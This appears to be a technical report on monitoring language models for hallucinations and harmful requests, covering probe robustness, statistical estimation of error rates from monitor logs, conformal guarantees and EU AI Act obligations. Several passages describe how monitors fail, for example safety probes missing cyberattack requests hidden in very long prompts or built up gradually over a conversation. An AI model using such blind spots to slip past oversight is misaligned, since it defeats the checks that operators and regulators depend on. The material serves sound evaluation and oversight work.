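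The threshold may fail even when the AUC holds up. Rathmayr and colleagues found that the default threshold worked poorly on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which seldom wrote unsupported content. A company that switches to a more accurate model could therefore see precision fall sharply, even though the monitor hasn't changed. Some monitors may also depend on how the writing model divides text into tokens. The LettucePrevent article gives this explanation for its detector's uneven results.

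### Does the signal come from self-knowledge?

If a probe detects fabrication using information that exists only inside the model that wrote the text, a probe on another model reading the same text should do worse. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tested this by training classifiers to find the first token of each unsupported passage. They trained them on the hidden states of Mistral 7B, which wrote the text, and on those of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that only read it.

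The researchers used PR-AUC, roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, because only 57 of the 11,914 test tokens began an unsupported passage. Random guessing would score 0.005. On text written by Mistral, the best classifier reading SmolLM2's hidden states scored 0.242, compared with 0.221 for the best one reading Mistral's own. The gap was larger when SmolLM2 wrote the text. A classifier reading the hidden states of the somewhat larger Gemma 2 scored 0.471, while the same method scored at most 0.362 on SmolLM2's own.

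The comparison with Mistral is weak evidence that other models' hidden states work better than Mistral's own. Gupta and Buscaldi ran it once, and two of the five types of classifier did better on Mistral's. The choice of layers can also matter more than the choice of model. In another test, one random selection of layers raised the PR-AUC from 0.330 to 0.380, a gain of 0.050, while SmolLM2's advantage over Mistral was only 0.021. The classifiers needed too much memory for live use, and most read the whole answer before labelling any token.

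It is stronger evidence for the more modest conclusion that much of the signal is in the text itself, because a small outside model came close to the writing model's own performance. This fits the results of Obeso and colleagues and of Rathmayr and colleagues, whose probes worked on text from models they had no access to. A high score is therefore better understood as the reading model's assessment of the text, and it doesn't show that the writing model "knew" it was inventing something.

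None of this rules out self-knowledge. RAGTruth is a poor test of it, because the evidence for each answer is in a document that any model can read. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't test a probe on the writer's own hidden states, so their results don't show how much access to the writer would add. A better test would use facts that the writer had learned and the outside model hadn't. If warnings from the writer's hidden states were then much more accurate than the outside model's, that would be evidence of self-knowledge.

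### Small and compressed models

Developers often compress a model to run on a phone or laptop by storing its weights with fewer digits. Mittal and Mittal tested four detectors on two 3-billion-parameter models compressed to 4 bits per weight. One detector used the model's token probabilities. The others sampled five more answers and compared word overlap, the spread of meanings (semantic entropy) or how often the samples contradicted the main answer (SelfCheckGPT). The table shows their AUCs on trivia questions:

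| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Rank | Qwen2.5-3B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.836 | 1 | 0.873 | 3 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 | 2 | 0.856 | 4 |
| Token probabilities | 0.718 | 3 | 0.887 | 2 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 4 | 0.892 | 1 |

Semantic entropy went from last place on Llama to first on Qwen, and its AUC was 0.20 higher. Word overlap went from first to third, although its AUC rose slightly. Of the six possible pairs of detectors, five swapped order, which gives a rank correlation of −0.80. (A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and −1 the exact reverse.)

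With only four detectors, however, a reversal at least this strong would happen by chance one time in six. The Qwen results are only 0.036 apart, and on each model all the detectors' confidence intervals overlap. The intervals are wide because both models answered so few questions correctly. Mittal and Mittal's advice to retest a detector on each model is sensible, but their data can't establish which detector is best on either model.

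The audit also can't show how compression affects a detector, because it tested both models only in compressed form. The reversal could come from any difference between Llama and Qwen. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally found more direct evidence about numerical precision. When they ran the observer at a different precision from the one used to train the probe, the AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. They haven't tested their released probes on compressed models, but this result shows that a seemingly technical change can matter as much as a change of subject.

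### Long inputs and different users

Google DeepMind tested safety probes under several such changes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The probes use the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a user's prompt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of them only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request might appear before, after or between long stretches of ordinary code.

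| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks missed in conversations | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learns which tokens to weight) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average over a 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
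| Attention probe, switched to the highest-scoring tokens in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens, so a short harmful request barely changes the result. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 0.9 and all the others score 0.1. The average is 0.5 in a 200-token prompt but 0.1001 in a 900,000-token prompt, which would average 0.1 without the harmful request. The attention probe can give important tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens can still outweigh them. The attention probe raised no false alarms on ordinary long prompts, so a lower threshold might have caught some of the attacks it missed.

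Using only the highest score in a prompt avoids this dilution, but longer prompts then have more chances to trigger a false alarm. The probe that switched to this method after training caught every long attack but also wrongly flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. Averaging scores over short windows gave a better balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the computing resources.

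Conversations remained difficult even for probes trained on them. In these tests, a user starts with harmless or ambiguous questions and gradually moves to an explicit request for an attack. The short-window probe missed 26% of these conversations, compared with 9% of short attacks. An operator who tests a monitor only on single questions could therefore overestimate how well it works in a chatbot.

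The false alarm rate also depends on the users. The same probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts, but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. If a company opened its coding assistant to security analysts, they could see false alarms nearly ten times as often as other programmers do.

These results concern prompts, not responses. The DeepMind researchers didn't test whether the probes could stop a response partway through, or how they handle a change of language. Li and Xue's results suggest that language could matter for monitors that check responses. At its default threshold, their probe did much worse on BeaverTails, which is in English, than on their own Chinese responses. The two sets also have different labels and subjects, so language may account for only part of the difference.

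Recall also falls when people deliberately try to avoid detection.

### When to test again

Six common changes can make an earlier test of a monitor out of date:

| Change | Why the scores may change | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A probe may not work on the new hidden states, and a different error rate changes precision | Recall and precision on the new model's own outputs |
| Compression | Lower numerical precision alters the hidden states and can alter the answers | The same texts on both versions, then new outputs |
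| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | New instructions can change the length and style of answers, and the hidden states behind them | Answers written under the new instructions |
| Document store | New formats, subjects or lengths may differ from the training data | Each type of document separately |
| User population | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests may become more common | False alarms for each main group of users |
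| Language | The monitor may have had little training in the new language | Recall and false alarms in each language |

The evidence is strongest for changes of model, subject and input length. For changes to system prompts, the argument is based mainly on how probes work, although Rathmayr and colleagues require the text given to their observer to have the same layout in use as in training.

A retest needs new outputs with reliable labels, because old outputs can't show which mistakes the changed system makes. It should measure the AUC and the error rates at the threshold in use. If the AUC stays about the same but false alarms rise, a new threshold may be enough. If the AUC falls towards 0.5, no threshold will help, and the monitor needs new training data or a replacement.

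## What can a log of scores say about a system's true error rate?

A log of scores alone is not enough to estimate a system's error rate, because the share of outputs that a monitor flags also depends on how often the monitor is wrong. If people also check a random sample of the outputs, they can combine the results with the log to estimate the error rate with a known margin of error. About a thousand checks are enough for a rough estimate of a 5% error rate, but supporting a claim that errors are extremely rare can require hundreds of thousands.

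### Flag rate and error rate

Suppose a log covers 1,000 names, dates and other entities, of which 50 (5%) are fabricated. The monitor has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%, close to the figures for Obeso and colleagues' best probe on long answers. It flags 35 of the 50 fabrications and 95 of the 950 genuine entities, or 130 entities. The flag rate is 13%, more than twice the true error rate, and the monitor's precision is 27% (35 of 130).

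In general,

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

The same monitor gives very different results as prevalence changes:

| True share fabricated | Share flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| 5% | 13% | 27% |
| 25% | 25% | 70% |
| 50% | 40% | 87.5% |

The flag rate equals the error rate only when 25% of the entities are fabricated. It is too high below that point and too low above it. A tenfold rise in fabrications, from 0.1% to 1% of entities, raises the flag rate by only about half a percentage point.

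Even a very accurate monitor loses precision when bad items are rare. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model that detects phishing and spam. Its precision was 99% on a test set in which about half the emails were bad, but 71% in a simulated inbox with 2% bad emails. The false positive rate was about 0.8% in both cases.

### Correcting for the monitor's mistakes

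Solving the equation for prevalence gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.05, the true 5%. But the result is only as good as the two error rates that go into it. With the flag rate still at 13% and recall at 70%, small changes in the false positive rate have a large effect:

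| False positive rate | Estimated share fabricated |
|---|---|
| 8% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 5.0% |
| 12% | 1.7% |
| 13% | 0% |

At a false positive rate of 14%, the estimate would be negative, a sign that at least one input is wrong. Errors in recall matter less here because recall applies to only the 50 fabricated entities, while the false positive rate applies to the 950 genuine ones. If recall were 60% or 80% instead of 70%, the estimate would be 6.0% or 4.3%. A false positive rate from a vendor's test set could easily be off by two points, so an operator needs fresh human checks of the system's own outputs.

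In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied this correction to model judges (language models that grade other models' answers). They had GPT-4.1-mini judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. They estimated the judge's error rates from human votes on 10% of the pairs, then used those rates to correct its verdicts on the other 90%. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models tested. The 95% confidence intervals (ranges built to contain the true value 95% of the time) contained the true share of wins in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

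### Adding a random sample checked by people

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the human checks differently. Instead of estimating recall and the false positive rate separately, it measures how far the monitor's flag rate is from the true error rate in a random sample, then subtracts that difference from the flag rate in the full log:

estimate = flag rate in log − (flag rate in sample − error rate in sample)

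Suppose a monitor flags 13.0% of the million entities in a log. People check 1,000 of the entities at random and find 52 fabrications, while the monitor flagged 128 of the same 1,000. The estimated fabrication rate for the whole log is 13.0% − (12.8% − 5.2%) = 5.4%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and adjusts it using the log, with a weight λ that depends on how informative the monitor is:

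estimate = error rate in sample + λ × (flag rate in log − flag rate in sample)

The best λ for this monitor is about 0.25, which gives 5.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 5.25%. A useless monitor would get a λ of zero, leaving the human result unchanged.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Applied to the running example, with 1,000 random checks and a very large log, their formulas give these margins of error:

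| Method | 95% margin around a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|
| Prevalence correction | ±3.2 points |
| PPI | ±2.0 points |
| Human checks alone, ignoring the log | ±1.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.2 points |

Two of the three methods that use the log do worse than human checks alone, because the monitor's many false alarms add more noise than its million verdicts remove. PPI++ does slightly better than human checks alone, an improvement equivalent to about 180 extra checks. With a better monitor, one with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, PPI++ would make 1,000 checks as informative as about 3,700.

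Lee and colleagues found something similar with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they assessed was accurate enough to make the prevalence correction more precise than a direct estimate from the same number of human labels. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that PPI can do worse than ordinary methods when there are very few labels, and its software requires at least 15 labels before it reports results. That minimum is far too low for rare errors, because 15 outputs from a system with a 5% error rate would contain fewer than one error on average.

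These methods also assume the human verdicts are correct. If the checkers miss a fifth of the fabrications and make no other mistakes, the methods will estimate a 5% error rate as 4%, however large the sample is.

### Why people must check unflagged outputs too

Organisations often have people review only what the monitor flags. In the running example, reviewers would check 130 entities and confirm 35 fabrications. This gives the monitor's precision, but the reviewers would not find the 15 fabrications it missed. If the monitor had missed 150, they would still confirm 35, although the system's error rate would be far higher.

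Chen and colleagues therefore assume that an output's chance of being checked by a person doesn't depend on whether the monitor flagged it or whether it is actually wrong. This holds for a simple random sample but not for a sample of alarms or user complaints.

An operator can still check flagged outputs at a higher rate than unflagged ones, provided the calculation accounts for it. Suppose a log has 13,000 flagged entities and 87,000 unflagged ones, and people check 500 from each group at random. They find 135 fabrications among the flagged entities (27%) and 9 among the unflagged (1.8%). Scaling each group back to its full size gives about 3,510 fabrications among the flagged entities and 1,566 among the unflagged, or 5.1% of the log. Dividing the 144 fabrications by the 1,000 checks would give 14.4%, because flagged entities make up half the sample but only 13% of the log.

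### Reusing old checks

Human checks cost money, so operators will want to reuse them. Suppose last quarter's sample showed a 5% error rate and a 13% flag rate. This quarter the error rate doubles to 10%, but the monitor's recall stays at 70% and its false positive rate at 10%, so the flag rate rises to 16%. PPI with last quarter's sample would subtract the old difference of 8 points and give 8%, which is too low. The prevalence correction would give the correct rate, (0.16 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 10%. Lee and colleagues prefer the prevalence correction for this reason, even though it has a wider margin of error.

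Their argument depends on the monitor making mistakes at the same rates as before. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for a judge's errors can pick the wrong winner when the error rates differ between models. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of a judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, and its 95% interval, from 19.4 to 49.3 points behind, excluded Gemma's actual lead.

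The cause is the denominator of the correction, which is recall minus the false positive rate. It is 0.60 in the running example, but for this judge it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a small number magnifies the effect of any mismatch in the error rates. PPI++, with separate human checks for each model, put Gemma 14.9 points ahead. The direction was right, but the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 still missed the true difference. Fiedler recommends publishing the denominator with a confidence interval, and making a weaker claim when the denominator is small.

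A monitor's error rates can also change even if the monitored system stays the same. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes an experiment that kept a set of answers fixed and changed only the examples in the judge's instructions. When most of the examples showed the judge accepting an answer, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one benchmark, but the judge's agreement with people did not improve. An equal skew towards rejection had no such effect. The experiment used only one judge, but it gives operators a reason to repeat the human checks after editing a judge's prompt.

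### Claims that errors are extremely rare

Some claims are much stronger than 5%. Pieces Technologies, a company whose software summarises hospital patients' records, advertised a rate of less than one severe hallucination per 100,000. To support such a claim, an organisation has to check enough outputs that finding no errors would be unlikely if the true rate were that high. If the rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding no error in n random outputs would be

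(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

If a system's true error rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding no errors in 300,000 random outputs would be about 5%. An organisation that checks that many and finds none can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, a rate below 1 in 100,000. If it finds one error, it needs about 474,000 checks in total to support the same claim, and if it finds two, about 630,000. At one minute each, 300,000 checks take 5,000 hours.

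The calculation assumes that the outputs are independent and that checkers notice every error. If they miss a fifth of errors, the number rises to 375,000. The error rate also depends on the unit counted. If each response contains 40 entities, one fabrication per 100,000 entities is about one per 2,500 responses.

The flag rate can't replace these checks. The monitor from the example would flag 10% of outputs from a system with no errors and 10.0006% from a system with 1 error in 100,000. Measuring the false positive rate precisely enough to detect that difference would take nearly 10 billion checked genuine outputs.

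The monitor is more useful for choosing what to check. Suppose it flags about 43,000 of the 430,000 outputs in a log, and people review all of those and find no errors. If the monitor's recall is 70%, this supports the same claim as 300,000 random checks with no errors, that the error rate is below about 1 in 100,000, with about a seventh of the work. But recall is hard to establish. If it were only 35% for the rare and serious errors, the same reviews would only support a claim that the rate is below about 2 in 100,000. Measuring recall on natural errors requires finding some first, and if they occur once in 100,000 outputs, finding 100 would take about 10 million outputs. Planted errors are easier to obtain, but the monitor may catch them more or less often than real ones.

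### What a calibrated score guarantees

If a monitor is well calibrated on live traffic, its average score equals the expected error rate, so an operator could estimate that rate by averaging the log. But people have to check the same traffic to establish that the monitor is calibrated on it, and calibration often fails when the prevalence of errors changes. In the running example, a flag means a 27% chance of fabrication, but the same flag would mean a 79% chance on a test set where 35% of entities were fabricated.

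Rathmayr and colleagues observed this problem with their Grounding Probes. The average gap between scores and observed frequencies was 0.07 to 0.09 across all of RAGTruth's test responses, but it reached 0.12 on individual tasks, where prevalence differed. A gap of 0.12 is more than twice the 5% error rate in the running example.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods set a threshold that limits one type of mistake, without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. To limit false alarms, an operator scores n outputs that people have confirmed to be good. For each new output, the software computes

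p = (1 + number of confirmed good outputs with an equal or higher score) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is at or below a chosen limit. With 999 confirmed good outputs and a limit of 1%, an alarm requires that no more than 9 of them score as high as the new one. If the new output is also good and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

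Bista and colleagues tested this on emails, with 2,000 confirmed legitimate examples and a false positive limit of 1%. A threshold chosen in the usual way, on a separate labelled set, gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false positive rate of 4.0% on the test emails. The conformal threshold reduced this to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. It gave only ten different scores, which left few possible thresholds, and the one that met the limit was much stricter than necessary.

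A limit on a monitor's false positive rate doesn't set an upper limit on the system's error rate. Suppose the monitor in the example has a recall of 70%, a flag rate of 13%, and a false positive rate guaranteed to be at most 10%. If the false positive rate is exactly 10%, the error rate is 5%. If the monitor never raises a false alarm, the error rate is 0.13 / 0.70, or 18.6%. The guarantee only establishes that the error rate is at least 5%, but an organisation trying to show compliance would want an upper limit.

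A limit on missed errors is more useful for estimating the true error rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) shows how to set one using responses known to be bad. With 99 such responses and a limit of 10%, the threshold may miss at most 9. If a threshold is guaranteed to catch at least 70% of bad outputs, and reviewers confirm that 3.5% of all outputs are both flagged and bad, the true error rate is at most 3.5 / 0.70 = 5%. The operator does not have to review a sample of unflagged outputs, provided that the known bad responses resemble the errors in live traffic. In the paper's tests on mathematical reasoning, the method kept missed errors within the chosen limits, but strict limits led to many false alarms.

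The method also handles the repeated-testing problem, because it counts false alarms per response. A good response counts as a false alarm if any of its steps triggers an alarm, and the threshold limits the share of good responses where this happens. An operator can choose a guarantee that holds on average over possible calibration sets, or a stricter one that holds for, say, 95% of them.

Monitors with the same guarantee can differ widely in how useful they are. When false alarms were limited to about 30% of Mistral 7B's correct solutions, a monitor based on a separate checking model caught more than 90% of the incorrect ones, while one based on Mistral's own token probabilities caught about half.

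### When new data differ from the calibration data

Conformal guarantees require the calibration outputs and the new outputs to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint probability. Results from language models show that this condition fails easily.

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tests a conformal method that selects a set of multiple-choice answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. The experiments varied only the numerical precision of the weights and the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads probability over its options. The questions and the trained models stayed the same. On MMLU-Pro with eight small models, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings differed,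 the average was 63.9% and the worst result was 50.8%. The effect varied by model and dataset, and some mismatches made the sets larger than necessary.

Changing the subject can have a similar effect. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) describes a rule meant to let through no more than 5% of reasoning with errors. When the rule was calibrated on arithmetic and then used on school word problems, it let through 14.8%. When it was calibrated on word problems and used on arithmetic, it let through 5.1%, but the method didn't guarantee a result that close to the target. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that tolerance of such changes varied between models, so an operator cannot assume that a method that tolerates them with one model will do so with another.

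Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that exchangeability is hard to justify for almost any deployed system, partly because users change their questions in response to earlier answers. Operators can recalibrate after changes they know about, but they may not know about all of them.

### Checking the results continuously

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one analysis at a sample size chosen in advance. Compliance teams are more likely to watch a dashboard that recalculates the interval as human checks arrive. If the interval is recalculated ten times, after evenly spaced batches of checks, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 19%, not 5%. A team that stops checking and publishes as soon as the interval falls below its target will therefore make false claims more often than a 95% confidence level implies.

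With a fixed schedule, the team can divide the 5% among the planned analyses. For twelve monthly analyses, each interval gets a 0.42% chance of error and becomes about 46% wider. For an unlimited number of analyses, there are "anytime-valid" intervals, which are meant to hold at every sample size at once. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this margin after n checks:

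rₙ = √( log(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n) )

Here δ is the accepted chance of error. With 10,000 checks and δ = 0.05, the margin is ±1.8 percentage points, compared with ±0.4 for an ordinary interval around a 5% error rate. Most of the extra width comes from the general inequality behind the formula, which doesn't get tighter when errors are rare and gives ±1.4 even for a single analysis. The margin is slightly too narrow to hold indefinitely if the true rate is near 50%, but it is more than wide enough at 5%.

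A similar method can decide when to raise an alarm within a single response. At each step, it computes how much more likely the scores so far would be if the response were bad than if it were good. For a 5% limit on false alarms, it raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 20. In theory, the limit holds for responses of any length. But software has to estimate the ratio from data, and in Schirmer and colleagues' tests on Mistral's mathematical reasoning, the method exceeded both the 5% and 10% limits. Their simpler conformal threshold stayed within its limits and detected errors earlier, although it caught fewer of them at strict settings.

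The log is much better at detecting a change than at measuring the error rate. Xie recommends change-point detection, which raises an alarm when a running statistic moves too far from its normal range, and suspending old guarantees until the operator has rebuilt them. Suppose the monitor in the example scores 10,000 independent entities a week and its flag rate rises from 13% to 16%. Random variation would almost never produce a change that large. Fabrications may have doubled from 5% to 10%, or the false positive rate may have risen from 10% to about 13% with no change in fabrications. The log looks the same in both cases, so people have to check a new random sample to find out which happened.

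## What do laws and regulators ask for that a score could help to show?

The European Union's AI Act requires the company behind any system it classes as high-risk to choose its own metrics, test against them, declare the accuracy that customers can expect and keep collecting evidence once the system is in use. The Act sets no maximum hallucination rate for these systems and names no metric for measuring one. Monitor scores can help with human oversight, logging and spotting changes, but they can't establish the declared accuracy unless people also check a sample of outputs. Regulators can also use ordinary consumer law, as the Texas attorney general did in 2024 to challenge a company's advertised hallucination rate.

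### Which systems the EU rules cover, and from when

A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, or because it is part of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. An ordinary customer-service chatbot usually falls under neither annex, so the duties below don't apply to it, even if it hallucinates often.

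Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is called the deployer.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It did not change the wording of Articles 9 and 12 to 15. For some Annex I products, however, the Commission may limit these duties where existing product law gives at least equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

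If a type of system is on the market before the new requirements start to apply to it, it can stay there without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. Replacing the language model inside a product could well count as a significant change. An operator should also retest a monitor after replacing the model.

The start date of Article 72, on monitoring after sale, is less clear, because the postponement doesn't mention the chapter that contains it. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a page from the technology law tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists the article as applying to Annex I products since 2 August 2026. That would be odd, because the postponement does cover the rules that decide which systems are high-risk and the requirements that the monitoring is meant to check. A cautious provider would start collecting data now, but it is hard to see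 what a regulator could test the data against before the later dates.

### Choosing a metric and declaring a result

A program that summarizes job applications and rates the candidates might state in a summary that an applicant led a team of 12 when she wrote 2. A monitor that compares the summary with the application might give "12" a score of 0.9.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the AI system is in use. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks, estimate them, adopt measures against them and take account of data from actual use. The European Commission's *Article 9* also requires the provider to test the AI system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Such a threshold is a pass mark for the whole system, not the score at which a monitor raises an alarm. For example, the provider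 might decide in advance that no more than 2% of summaries may contain an unsupported claim.

Scores can help testers find such claims, but the pass mark has to apply to real errors. If the provider defined its metric as the share of summaries that the monitor flags, a monitor that missed most errors could let the program pass with far more than 2% of its summaries wrong. A regulator could object that this metric doesn't suit the purpose, but Article 9 doesn't explicitly rule it out.

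A monitor can also be one of the measures against risk. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and to control the risks they can't eliminate. A provider that relies on a monitor should therefore expect to explain why a better design couldn't have prevented the errors. The provider also has to judge the remaining risk acceptable, which depends on how much the monitor misses.

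The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and consistent performance throughout the system's life, but gives no figure. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and requires providers to declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* adds that the instructions must cover any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy.

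For the recruitment program, a useful declaration might read:

"Recruiters checked a random sample of 2,000 summaries of English-language applications. They found an unsupported claim in 1.9% of them (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 2.6%). We have not tested applications in other languages or longer than ten pages."

The monitor's scores could help the provider find the circumstances that Article 13 covers. If the flag rate is much higher for long applications, those are the ones to check next. The provider couldn't replace the recruiters' checks with average scores, though.

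If the deployer's staff see the scores, the instructions should probably explain them, because Article 13 covers the information deployers need to interpret a system's output. A recruiter who sees "0.8" beside a sentence needs to know what the monitor compared the sentence with and how often sentences with that score are wrong.

Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. A monitor that stops a doubtful summary and sends the recruiter to the original application could be part of such a plan. The best evidence for it would come from tests with planted errors and tests in which the monitor breaks down. The second kind of test matters because some filters, including Microsoft's, let text through unchecked when they fail.

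### Logs and the people who use them

Article 12 is the easiest of these duties for scores to help meet. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale and follow its operation. An alarm about an unsupported claim is plausibly one such event.

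Article 12 lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified a match. Providers of other systems must decide for themselves which events are relevant. Article 12 doesn't require recorded scores to be accurate, so a complete log of a poor monitor's scores could still help a provider comply, and compliance is not evidence that the system is accurate.

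*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs are not enough when people and AI systems share high-risk work. These logs typically hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors, but the paper traces many serious failures to causes outside those records, such as unclear roles and breakdowns in oversight. Its conclusion that ordinary logs don't satisfy Article 12 is debatable, because the article doesn't list these causes. But the practical criticism is sound. If the log holds only a score of 0.9 for "12", nobody can tell from it whether the recruiter saw the alarm, opened the application or rated the candidate on the false figure anyway.

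The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system, such as the recruiter, be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. A real-time score is more useful for this requirement than for any other in the Act, because it can direct someone to a doubtful sentence before they act on it. Stopping text without involving a person may reduce a risk under Article 9, but it doesn't provide the human oversight that Article 14 requires.

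The article also requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A score can worsen this bias if people treat unflagged text as verified, because they then won't check for errors the monitor missed.

A provider needs evidence about the reviewers as well as the monitor to show that oversight works. It could give recruiters summaries with planted errors, show the scores to half of them, and compare how many errors each half catches. If the recruiters who see scores catch more of the errors the monitor flags but fewer of the ones it misses, the monitor has changed which errors get through, and the provider can decide whether that is an improvement.

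### Monitoring after sale

Providers' main duty is to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how their systems perform, in proportion to the risks, according to *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*, SpringLex's unofficial copy of that part of the Act. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies.

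Scores cover every output at little expense, so a sudden rise in the flag rate can prompt a new round of human checks. That fits the purpose given in the AI Act's definitions, which is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the definitions in its marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

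Scores are much weaker evidence that a system still complies. The monitor from the previous section flags 13% of names and dates when 5% are fabricated. Suppose the provider switches to a new model whose fabrications are twice as common, at 10%, but harder to detect, so recall falls from 70% to 40%. If the false positive rate stays at 10%, the monitor now flags 4% of all names and dates correctly and 9% wrongly. The total is still 13%, so a compliance team watching the dashboard would see no change. A monitoring plan that relies on scores therefore also needs people to check a random sample of outputs, at regular intervals and after every significant change.

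A provider's advertising can affect what it has to monitor. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and both the sales materials and the instructions help define that purpose. If the provider advertises the recruitment program as a replacement for reading applications, it will struggle to argue later that recruiters were supposed to catch the errors.

The authorities can also ask to see the evidence. The text in EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, gives new powers to the Commission's AI Office. The Office supervises systems whose provider also made the general-purpose model inside them, with some exceptions, including products under Annex I. It can order a company to give access to a system, explain it and keep relevant data. It can also fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. A company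 that answered a question about errors with its flag rate would risk a fine, because even an accurate flag rate could mislead.

### When the law asks whether a filter works

A new ban in the Omnibus is its closest thing to a legal test for monitors. It covers AI systems made to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers general systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it.

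A recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) gives examples of safeguards, including training a model to refuse, runtime prompt guardrails, and systems that classify and filter content. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking account of foreseeable attempts to bypass them.

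This test is mainly about images, video and audio, so the text monitors described earlier would only play a supporting part, such as screening prompts. For any filter, the word "demonstrably" means that the provider needs results on requests that should be blocked, including some that testers have tried to disguise. A record that the filter was running isn't enough, nor is a count of blocked requests, which leaves out everything the filter missed. The provider also has to correct misuse that it observes or that others report, so it needs a way to receive complaints about output that the filter passed.

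### Standards and guidance

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could settle some of what the Act leaves open. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its *Official Journal*, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

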